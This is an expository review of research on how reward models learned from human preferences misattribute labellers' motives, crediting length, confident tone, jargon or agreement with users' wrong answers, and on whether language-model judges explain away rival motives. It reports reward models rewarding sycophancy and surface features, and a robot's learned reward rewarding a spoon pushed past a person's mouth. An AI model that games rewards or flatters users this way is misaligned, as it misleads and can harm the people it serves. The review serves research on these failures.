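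*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case, in which users' engagement raises both the quality of a reply's content and its length. Preference equals twice the content quality plus noise, and the reward model has only a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, though its true effect is zero. Doubling the preference in the worked example would double the length weight there to 0.73, which is similar in size. Both results are regression calculations, and neither involved training a reward model on text.

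Fokoué removes the false weight by first subtracting from both the preference and the content measure whatever length can predict. The developer has to specify which feature is spurious. In a linear model, swapping the roles of content and length would return the false 0.53 as if it were a real effect.

The regression is sound as a prediction. If two replies look equally accurate in noisy data, the longer one probably is more accurate, and a Bayesian learner would also use length as a clue. But when a policy is trained to maximise the score, padding a reply by one unit raises the score by 0.37 points, almost as much as the 0.39 for a real one-unit gain in accuracy. Once the policy pads every reply, length no longer indicates accuracy. A learner that had recorded length as evidence of accuracy, rather than as something people want, could then stop relying on it, but a reward model has only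 a slope for length, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Credit from the first step

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for training a policy directly on preference pairs, uses the same logistic loss. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a spurious feature gains weight under DPO. Chosen replies may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with features that people do care about. Both are properties of the data source, so the paper argues that more pairs from the same source will not remove the false weight.

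Unlimited data in which accuracy and length varied separately would bring the weight on length to zero if labellers followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model measured accuracy without error. Real data are unlikely to meet those conditions, as the measurement example suggests. Training also gives length some credit early on. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which summarises earlier work by Moya's group, the policy learns an average difference between chosen and rejected replies from the first step. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the gap in length between chosen and rejected replies is 60% of the gap in accuracy, so after one step length has 60% of accuracy's weight. Later steps have to remove that credit.

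Moya and colleagues reduce reliance on spurious features by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good replies that differ only in a spurious feature, such as length, with the winner picked at random. A policy that favours the longer reply in a tie will be wrong half the time, so training lowers its weight on length. In their experiments, which included large language models, carefully selected ties reduced this reliance about as much as a larger random selection of ties.

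### The easier feature learns first

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if labellers always choose reply A, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the difference in that feature between the two replies, multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives A. This multiplier is 0.5 when the replies have equal scores, 0.12 when A leads by 2 points and 0.018 when A leads by 4. If A already leads by 4 points because of its length, the weight on accuracy changes at about one twenty-eighth of the rate it would if the scores were equal.

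Ordinary training contains a kind of explaining away. When one feature already accounts for a choice, that choice adds little credit to any other feature. But the feature that keeps the credit is the one the model learned first, which may not be the one people wanted.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient is the signal used to adjust a network's weights. They analysed a simplified network trained on data where one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Either feature, when present, identifies the class perfectly. If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident based on the first, its confidence in an example with only the second feature is at most 72%.

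They also brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a training set. A standard network trained on this set classified new pictures with the same alterations perfectly, but got 43.2% of unaltered pictures right, which is worse than guessing. Ears and whiskers were visible throughout training, but once the network could tell the animals apart by brightness, there was almost no error left from which it could learn those features.

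Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation*: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength, trained with a logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. In one experiment, networks had to tell low digits from high ones, and colour matched the correct label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

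Penalising large outputs instead of large weights raised the score on coloured digits to 68.4%, although the researchers used test images to tune the settings. The network still learned colour, but the penalty made its colour-based predictions less confident, which left enough error for it to learn shape as well. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is the right one, because it keeps the network from learning accidental details.

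Networks can also rely on a feature because it is simple, even when more complex features predict better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight segments a boundary needs to separate the two classes. In one artificial dataset, a simple feature could predict the class 95% of the time, and each of several complex features could do so every time. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, but scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones perfectly.

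The choice of training algorithm may reduce this bias. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam learned a wider range of features than ordinary gradient descent, and did better on six standard datasets with spurious features. But Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam did not help in their simplest example.

None of these starvation and simplicity experiments used reward models. Most of the networks learned from images or artificial data points, whereas a reward model starts as a language model that already represents much about its text. Vasudeva and colleagues included two text datasets, but their networks classified texts instead of scoring replies. But reward models train with the same error term, and length is surely easier to detect than accuracy, so it is reasonable to expect the effect in them too. These experiments cannot show how large it would be.

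### Blocking in animals and people

Psychologists had found a close parallel in the blocking effect, named after Leon Kamin. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same food. Later, the animal responds less to the tone than it would have done without the earlier training on the light. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this with an update much like the one that trains a reward model:

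change in weight = learning rate × strength of the cue × (reward received − reward predicted).

If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, a tone later added to the light gains no weight, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. This effect is called blocking. In a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the error shrinks but never reaches zero, so a motive learned first only partially blocks a rival, and long training can weaken the blocking.

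People also tend to give a cue less credit for an outcome when another cue present already predicts it. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes a typical experiment in which participants learn that cue A produces an outcome, then see the outcome follow A and B together, and C and D together. They often rate B as a much less likely cause than C or D, although the outcome has followed all three equally often.

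Blocking is sensible here because the participants have seen A produce the outcome alone, which is good evidence that B was unnecessary. In a reward model, length may block accuracy without such evidence. If the two appear together from the start and length is easier to learn, length will reduce the error first, as if the model had already been trained on it alone. Accuracy then loses credit to length, even though it is the truer explanation.

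### When more data changes the winner

A network will sometimes abandon an easy feature if it sees enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, is

cost of describing the rule + N × cost of each label given the rule,

where N is the number of examples. A simple rule costs little to describe but predicts less well, so its mistakes add up as N grows. To take invented numbers, suppose a length rule costs 100 bits plus 0.8 bits per choice, and an accuracy rule costs 2,100 bits plus 0.6 bits per choice. The accuracy rule saves 0.2 bits on each choice, so it repays its extra 2,000 bits after 10,000 choices. Below that number, length gives the shorter description.

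Marty and colleagues tested this on small networks that sorted handwritten digits into low and high. In one set of tests, colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and the networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew. In another, shape was right only 85% of the time, and the networks could do better by memorising up to 200 watermark patterns that showed how to interpret the colour. With enough data, they switched from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless on images with new patterns. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across both sets of tests, though the theory predicts a sudden switch and the networks switched gradually.

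The theory also suggests why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that predicted the labels perfectly. The simple feature left only a tenth of the examples undecided, so learning a complex one would have saved about 0.1 bits per example, compared with 1 bit if the simple feature had been absent. A network would therefore need roughly ten times as much data for the complex feature to be worth learning.

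The watermark result is more worrying for developers of reward models. More data pushes a model towards whatever best predicts the labellers' choices. That will be accuracy if the labellers judged accuracy well, but otherwise it may be a complicated mix of their habits. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, which should help accuracy compete with length. But those features could also include the labellers' subtler habits.

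### Evidence from reward models in training

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of these effects in actual reward models, built from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language models. For each preference pair, they used simple rules to make copies of the chosen reply with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, they measured how much these changes altered the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one and whether they reversed the preference. They then gave pairs that were sensitive to the changes less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss.

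The smaller model's accuracy on the hard portion of RM-Bench, a test where surface features are a poor guide to quality, depended on when the team measured this sensitivity:

| When the team measured sensitivity | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|
| Never (standard training) | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the best version stopped surface features from misleading the model overall but did not make it good at these pairs. The larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reliance on surface features emerges during training, so a pair that looks harmless at the start may become harmful later. This fits the gradient starvation account, in which what a model learns from each pair depends on what it has already learned. But the team didn't track the order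 in which the models learned features, and frequent reweighting might have helped for some other reason.

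## Whether trained reward models credit the wrong motive

To show that a reward model credits the wrong motive, researchers need to find that its scores respond to a feature such as length even when the reply's quality stays the same, and that they respond more than people's judgments do. Quality has to stay the same because long replies often score well for being better, for instance more accurate. The comparison with people is needed because labellers may want longer replies, and a model that rewards length as much as they do has inferred their preference correctly.

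Raw correlations fail the first condition and can even have the wrong sign. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used five reward models to score the replies in RewardBench 2, a standard test. All five tended to score longer replies higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. But when the researchers lengthened correct solutions to maths problems, four of the five models became less likely to score them above a wrong answer.

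Finding a feature inside a reward model doesn't show whether the model credits the wrong motive either, because that depends on how the final score uses the feature. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a reply had properties such as correctness or verbosity. The classifiers were right about correctness 69% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, and 70% and 73% of the time with two reward models from the same family. Much of the information is therefore present before reward training begins.

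### Five reward models under test

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which share a training pipeline but start from different language models. One of these three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fourth model came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on a small network called DeBERTa.

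| Reward model | Scores a short correct answer above a wrong one | Scores a long correct answer above a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
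| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |

For the length test, a small language model solved school maths problems repeatedly, and the researchers picked one correct solution (averaging 171 words) and one wrong solution (averaging 184) to each problem. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length, but scored the correct one higher 84% of the time once it was much longer, so it was evidently rewarding length.

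The four newer models instead marked down padded replies. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. Marking down padding is reasonable, but someone who wants the right answer is unlikely to accept a wrong one to avoid padding. Some of the rewrites may have introduced errors, which would justify part of the drop in score.

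In the hedging test, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 23 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher, though hedging would have been more honest. Skywork-Llama-8B did so on 99% of the maths questions. A confident tone is a fair sign of accuracy when nothing better is available, but these models could often identify the correct answer without it.

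Accuracy also varied with the position of the correct option in the question. The standard deviation across positions was up to 28 points for DeBERTa and 17 for the newer models, but below one point in the best case. Users don't want an answer because of its place in a list, so attributing that preference to them is wrong whatever the labellers were like.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions for which a model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and the models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. DeBERTa's figure is hard to interpret because it favoured the user's suggestion only 60% of the time even when the suggestion was right. Any added sentence seems to have disrupted its scoring. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured right suggestions almost every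 time and wrong ones 58% of the time, which looks much more like rewarding agreement itself.

The evidence on style is weaker. The researchers tested whether a reward model's scores rose or fell when a reply resembled the writing of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable the reply was under that model compared with the other nine. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. But the 4,800 replies also differed in quality, so the correlations could reflect better or worse answers rather than style.

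Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over examples with a feature and subtracted the average over matched examples without it, which gave a direction for that feature. They removed the part of a reply's activity that lay along this direction and computed a new score from what remained.

For hedging, this reduced the average loss of accuracy from 23 points to about zero. It also cut the gap between short and long correct answers to at most six points. It reduced the effect of order in some models but not others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed.

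Sycophancy was hard to correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on one set of questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, agreement with right suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%. The correction reduced credit for agreement whether the user was right or wrong, even though a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Explaining away would lower the credit only where something else accounted for the choice. Fein and colleagues also class style as resistant to correction, because it is hard to separate from content.

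### Comparing reward models with people

Fein and colleagues didn't show their pairs to people, so their study doesn't show whether the second condition holds. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and reward models the same pairs. They used GPT-4o to produce two versions of a reply that differed mainly in one feature, with 100 pairs for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

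| Feature strengthened | Reward models favour it | People favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | 90% | About as often |
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much less often |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Across all features and models, the verdicts conflicted on 39% of pairs. For length, the models and people leaned in opposite directions, and the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error in a sample of 100.

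Jargon is the most instructive case. The reward models favoured it slightly less than half the time, so they had no general preference for it, but they did not penalise it as people did. In a sample of their training data, when only one reply contained jargon, that reply won 54% of the time. Jargon probably accompanied expertise in many of those pairs, which would explain the wins. People mostly rejected jargon when they saw it by itself, while the models still gave it some of the credit. This fits a failure to explain away, but the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data, and a difference between the two groups could produce the same figures.

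These percentages show which reply scored higher but not by how much. A reward model that gave longer replies an extra 0.1 points would favour the longer one in every pair where nothing else differed, but under the Bradley–Terry formula it would predict that only 52% of people would choose it. The percentages therefore show that the models often favour the wrong reply, but not how strongly they would push a policy towards such replies. The vagueness figures need extra caution because three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

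Language models prompted to act as judges did worse on sycophancy. They favoured the more agreeable reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

### Intended features and spoilers

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong attributions with a regression instead of rewritten pairs. They studied two OpenAssistant reward models built on DeBERTa, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every reply for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 "spoiler" features that developers did not mean to teach, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

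Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 in the model trained with it. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second. The extra data therefore increased the credit given to an intended feature and reduced the credit given to a spoiler, but eloquence still raised the score substantially. Part of that remaining effect may be an artefact, because GPT-4 Turbo gave only yes-or-no labels. If eloquent replies were also more helpful in ways those labels missed, the regression would have attributed the effect of that helpfulness to eloquence.

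The model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these may not be wrong attributions, because the labels are doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two replies as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its ratings matched the labels on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Either many of the labels on the pairs both got wrong were mistakes, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share a bias. Revel and colleagues could not rule out a shared bias without the pretraining data.

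A rewriting test gave clearer but smaller effects. The researchers had another language model change the style of 1% of the pairs and kept those whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the labellers fell by three points. Making the chosen reply less positive in tone raised the odds of a new disagreement by 13%, and making the rejected reply more positive raised them by 12%. Changing the eloquence had no statistically significant effect, which is another reason to doubt the regression's figure for it.

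### When labellers do want the feature

Some of these results are better read as reward models correctly identifying preferences that developers dislike. The clearest example is people's preference for lists, which a developer may think chatbots overuse. In pairs rewritten to remove most other differences between the replies, the reward models favoured the more structured reply 90% of the time. This was about as often as people did, and the models disagreed with people on only about 13% of the pairs. People also preferred structure more strongly in these pairs than in the training data, where structured replies had won only 66% of the time, so the models' higher rate need not be an exaggeration.

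Agreement with the user is harder to classify. Reward models and people favoured the more agreeable reply at similar rates, which suggests that the models had learned a real preference. But the models and people disagreed on 41% of the individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random, so they often favoured agreement on different questions.

Those pairs also involved mild agreement with opinions on questions such as whether modern art is lazy, whereas the tests by Fein and colleagues used factual questions and wrong answers. Few people would, on reflection, want a chatbot to confirm a wrong sum, but a labeller who had made the same mistake would choose the reply that confirmed it. A reward model trained on that choice would serve the user badly even if it accurately predicted what such labellers prefer.

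For length, jargon and vagueness, the defence fails on present evidence, since people shown those features in isolation mostly turned them down.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers don't have to infer what labellers want if they write the true reward themselves. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this with three simulated robot tasks. They generated about 52,000 preferences from a known reward, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned score.

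| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which kept falling as the spoon passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward scored this above successful feeding, so the error was in what the reward model credited, not in the robot's training. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved the results. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward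 confusion.

The warning about test accuracy has held up well, and it matches the later finding that correlated features cause most of their errors on pairs unlike the training data. We can infer little about language reward models from the sizes of these failures, because the robots' reward models did not start from a network pretrained on a large amount of text.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that length was correlated with labellers' choices in preference datasets, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues. Reward models still respond to length when quality stays the same, but it is no longer safe to assume that they favour longer answers, because the direction depends on the model and the task, as the maths results show. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that preference models often favoured agreement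 with the user over a correct answer, according to Fein and colleagues. That finding has held up better, since all five of Fein and colleagues' models still favoured agreement on questions they could answer.

### Attributions that come from pretraining

Some of what a reward model values may come from its pretraining rather than from anybody's choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any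 reward training.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs. Two reward models from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

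Both models in each comparison learned from the same choices, so the choices cannot explain why they differ. Preference pairs seldom bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where the data provide little evidence, a reward model's judgment comes from the network it started from, much as a Bayesian learner falls back on its initial beliefs. Results for the three Skywork models tested by Fein and colleagues hint that the starting network's influence extends beyond single words. The models shared a training pipeline but differed widely in how often they favoured the user's wrong answer, although one was also much smaller than the others.

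A one-word answer is very different from an ordinary reply, and nobody has shown how much these leanings affect a trained policy. But they complicate the search for wrong attributions. If a reward model credits a motive because of its pretraining, examining the labellers' choices more closely will not reveal why.

### A direct test of explaining away

The experiments so far in this section measure how much credit a finished model gives to a feature. They don't directly test for explaining away, in which that credit falls when the data show that another motive was enough to explain the choice. A model could partly make this correction and still credit length too much, or it could credit length correctly for some other reason.

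Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, come closer. They added training pairs in which a language model had improved or damaged a reply on one quality, such as factual accuracy. They also added ties, in which two replies are attached to an unrelated question that neither answers, so the reward model has to learn to ignore their other differences. With both additions, a preference model built on Gemma 2 9B improved from 81% to 88% on the original RewardBench. Versions with ties did better than a version with only the quality pairs.

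The quality pairs supply the kind of information that explaining away needs, because they show that a response's accuracy can win a comparison by itself. But the results are benchmark accuracies, which would also rise if the model became better at recognising accurate responses. They do not show how much less credit the model gave to length or any other named feature.

A direct test would train matched reward models that differ only in whether their data show that accuracy is sufficient. All the models would receive the same core pairs from the earlier example, where the more accurate reply is always longer and only the sum of the two weights, 2 points, can be identified. They would also each receive the same number of extra pairs, in which both replies are the same length.

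| Extra pairs | Expected weight on accuracy | Expected weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Replies differ only in politeness (control) | 1 | 1 |
| The more accurate reply wins 88% | 2 | 0 |
| The more accurate reply wins 50% | 0 | 2 |

The even split in the control row is only an illustration, since the real split would depend on the training method and the starting network. Length never varies in the extra pairs, so they contain no direct evidence about it. If the second model gives length less credit than the control does, it must be dividing the credit for the core pairs differently. The earlier experiments on UltraFeedback could not show this, because both features varied in their informative pairs and the models could learn each weight directly.

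The third model is a check on another possible explanation, that any extra training on accuracy lowers the weight on length, whatever the labels show. If so, the weight on length would fall in the third model too, whereas explaining away predicts that it will rise.

To measure how much credit a reward model gives to length, researchers would lengthen new replies without changing their accuracy and record how much the score rose. They would compare the result with a plain logistic regression fitted to the true feature values, which shows how large a correction the data justify. Suppose an extra unit of length adds 1 point in the control model, 0.6 in the second model and 0 in the regression. The second model has then made 40% of the justified correction.

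The first round should use simulated choices, so that the true motive is known, and later rounds should use real labellers. Each condition needs several training runs and at least two starting networks, given what Christian and colleagues found. The extra pairs should be mixed into the core pairs in some runs and added after them in others. If the model's error were corrected only when the sets were mixed, that would be explaining away, but it would depend on the old choices staying in the training data.

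## Whether language models discount a motive when they reason in words

Some preference models are language models that read a prompt and two replies, then write out some reasoning before naming the better reply. Unlike a model that outputs only a score, such a judge could list the reasons a person might have had for a choice, and lower its belief in one when another already explains the choice. Researchers have mostly used puzzles from psychology to test whether language models reason this way.

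### Two causes and one effect

The standard puzzle describes two independent causes that each produce the same effect. Psychologists call this structure a collider, because the two causal arrows meet at the effect. In one version, participants read that high urbanisation causes high social mobility, and that low interest in religion also causes it. They then learn that a society has high mobility and high urbanisation, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that interest in religion is low. Another question says that urbanisation is low. Someone who explains away will give a higher rating when urbanisation is low, because something else must then account for the mobility. With ratings converted to probabilities, the measure is

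explaining away = P(cause 1, given the effect without cause 2) − P(cause 1, given the effect with cause 2).

A result of zero or less means there was no explaining away. For the labeller who would have picked reply A from either motive alone, the correct value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each motive adding two points, the correct value is only 0.64 − 0.53 = 0.11.

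The psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann gave the puzzle to 48 students, who scored about 0.09. Although they were told the causes were independent, the students also tended to think one cause more likely when the other was present, even before they knew about the effect.

A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the puzzle gives no information about how strong the causes are. Suppose each cause is present half the time. A reader who thinks that each one, when present, produces the effect half the time, and that unmentioned causes produce it 40% of the time, should also score 0.09. A reader who puts those figures at 90% and 5% should score 0.43. But the students' other answers suggest that they discounted too little. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) fitted a causal model to each student's full set of answers, and the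 model's average settings imply a score of about 0.18.

### The same puzzle for language models

Dettki and colleagues gave the questions to four language models and asked for a number without an explanation. GPT-4o discounted most, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

The models also relied more than the students on prior knowledge of the subject. The psychologists had chosen unfamiliar topics and reversed some of the stories, so that some students read that high urbanisation causes low mobility. The story had little effect on the students' answers. On a scale that went up to 3, the strengths of the two causes in the fitted causal models differed by only 0.12 for the average student, but by at least 0.45 for every language model. A judge with a similar tendency might assume from the start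 that one motive is usually stronger, and discount the other too heavily.

Newer models do better on the puzzle. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 of them, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Most discounted much more than the students, and most treated the causes as independent. In a companion paper, Dettki's *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), 27 of 30 combinations of model and settings showed some explaining away, and 24 showed more than the students did.

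Step-by-step reasoning strengthened discounting in many models, especially those that had discounted little, such as Claude 3 Haiku. But Dettki found that it slightly weakened discounting in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which already discounted strongly.

The 2026 study also changed the wording of the prompts. Some prompts replaced the names of the causes and the effect with random strings of letters and digits, so that models could not draw on knowledge of cities or religion. Others included irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or lines from a different story. The irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way whatever the wording, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent unless it reasoned step by step. Nobody gave the altered puzzles to people, so the study can't show whether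 people would have done better.

These results are encouraging for judges that write out their reasoning, since two long replies contain a lot of distracting text. But the assumption behind strong discounting on the puzzle could be a weakness elsewhere. Dettki and colleagues found that most of the models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and left little room for unmentioned ones, while people left more. A labeller's choice nearly always has unmentioned causes, such as habit, fatigue or a misread sentence. If each motive only makes the choice somewhat more likely, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the correct discount is 0.11, and the students' 0.09 is closer to it than a model's 0.4 would be. A judge that discounted by 0.4 would give accuracy too little credit whenever the chosen reply was also flattering.

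### What people infer from somebody's choice

In a collider puzzle, the solver is given the possible causes of an effect and has to judge one of them. Inferring a preference is harder, because the observer has to work out what else could have led to the choice. Suppose Alice picks a lunch box with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If no other box had a cookie, she may have picked it for the cookie and not care about aubergine.

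In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) propose that people handle such cases by reasoning backwards from a choice to preferences, using a model of how people choose. In this model, an option's value is the sum of the values of its contents, and people follow the noisily rational rule. Bayes' rule then turns a choice into probabilities for what the person likes.

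In a simplified example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 points to the person choosing, and has a 40% chance of being worth 2. The table shows how different choices change that probability for sweet X.

| Observed choice | Probability that X is worth 2 points |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.40 |
| A bag with X and A, over a bag with X and B | 0.40 |
| A bag with X and A, over a bag with B | 0.45 |
| X alone, over A | 0.51 |
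| X alone, over A and over B | 0.56 |

Choosing a bag that contains both X and A is weaker evidence that someone wants X than choosing a bag that contains only X, because A may explain the choice. When every bag contains X, the choice provides no evidence about whether they want it.

Jern and colleagues tested this account by having 85 students each rank 47 choices by how strongly they suggested a liking for sweet X or, in a second version, a tolerance for a particular electric shock. The model's rankings correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Another model, which ranked choices only by how likely they would be if X were the person's favourite, had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. Somebody who loves X would almost certainly take a bag of X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet, but so would nearly everybody else, so a model that ignores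 other explanations for a choice tends to get the order backwards.

Another experiment, with 160 people, compared pairs of choosers. In one pair, Lee took a bag containing X and A and turned down two other bags of two sweets, while Rachel took X alone and turned down two single sweets. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests a stronger liking, but A could also have been a reason for Lee's choice. On average, participants thought Rachel liked X more, as the model predicted.

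People therefore take rival motives into account when they judge what somebody likes. They can do this and still discount too weakly on the collider puzzle, because a ranking can be right even if every correction is too small. Individuals also varied, and in the version with shocks, a rule based on a single feature, such as how many shocks the person had accepted, described 21 of 39 participants better than the full model did.

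### Models that expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the same 47 choices to five language models in 2024. GPT-4o compared the choices two at a time. For sweets, its overall ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 when it reasoned step by step and 0.65 when it answered directly. The direct answers were closer to a simple measure of how surprising each choice was. For shocks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. Writing out the reasoning helped GPT-4o consider other explanations.

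A model can agree with people about what a choice means and still be wrong. In another test, the models predicted which of two gambles people would take in nearly 10,000 problems for which the real choices were known. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, overestimate how rationally others behave.

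This matters for attribution because some rival explanations of a choice are not motives. A judge may weigh competing motives well and correctly infer that a labeller who liked the flattery need not have cared about accuracy. But if it assumes that labellers choose carefully, it will still overlook the possibility that the labeller skimmed both replies and picked the longer one.

The models in these tests are long out of date. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a later study in which AI systems also overestimated how strategically people think. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov's *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made 12 models choose products as people do. However, that study tested the models' own choices, not what they assume about other people.

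### Making the model consider each motive

A developer can also make a language model work through the alternatives in a fixed order. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. A language model lists possible preferences, such as "likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican".
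2. For each one, it estimates how likely a person with that preference would be to take each available action.
3. Once the person acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of every preference on the list.

In the main test, somebody walks through a set of rooms to find lunch. They pass the Chinese restaurant, keep going until they see that the Japanese one is closed, then turn back and eat Chinese food. The closed restaurant explains the final choice, and the detour suggests that they wanted Japanese food.

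Asked directly for the probabilities of 20 possible preferences, GPT-4o gave the correct one 1.2%, less than the 5% an even split would give. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%, and the full system gave 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open instead of closed and the person still turned back, the full system gave the same preference only 0.3%, so it had taken the closure into account.

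GPT-4o discounted more than any other model in the 2025 collider comparison, but it did very badly on the restaurant task when asked directly. The collider puzzle stated that two things cause the effect, whereas in the restaurant task GPT-4o had to infer that a closed door could explain a meal. That is closer to what a judge of real preference pairs has to do.

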